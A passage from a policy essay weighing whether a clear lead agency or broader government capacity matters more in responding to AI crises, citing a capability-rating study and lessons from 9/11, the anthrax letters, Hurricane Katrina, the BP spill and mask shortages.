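Some experts consider the choice of leader secondary. Cilluffo and Sellers argue that clear objectives, authority and accountability matter more than whether a czar, a task force or an existing agency leads. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise. Chatham House points out that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because the necessary agencies and laws already existed.

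The study by Mengesha and colleagues gives this view some numerical support. They rated 13 government capabilities against a set of imagined AI crises. Mobilizing institutions ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when they counted only measures that could decisively change the outcome, it qualified in 4 percent of the scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with a clear leader could still fail if it lacked one capability. The researchers treat these figures cautiously because they did the rating themselves and left 52 other capabilities for later.

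The largest losses in the past cases mostly support the objection. A clearer lead agency would not have given FEMA buses in New Orleans, shown the Coast Guard how to close BP's well or ended the worldwide shortage of masks. It probably would not have corrected the CDC's mistake about sealed envelopes either.

The objection is weaker when it treats information and leadership as separate problems. With American 77 and the anthrax particle sizes, some officials had facts that others needed, and nobody had the job of getting those facts to them. In New Orleans, a dispute over who was responsible helped delay federal police who were available.

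Naming a clear lead is also much quicker than building new capacity. The president could decide in a single directive who settles a dispute between the FBI and HHS over shutting down a model, whereas replacing the staff that CISA has lost could take years.
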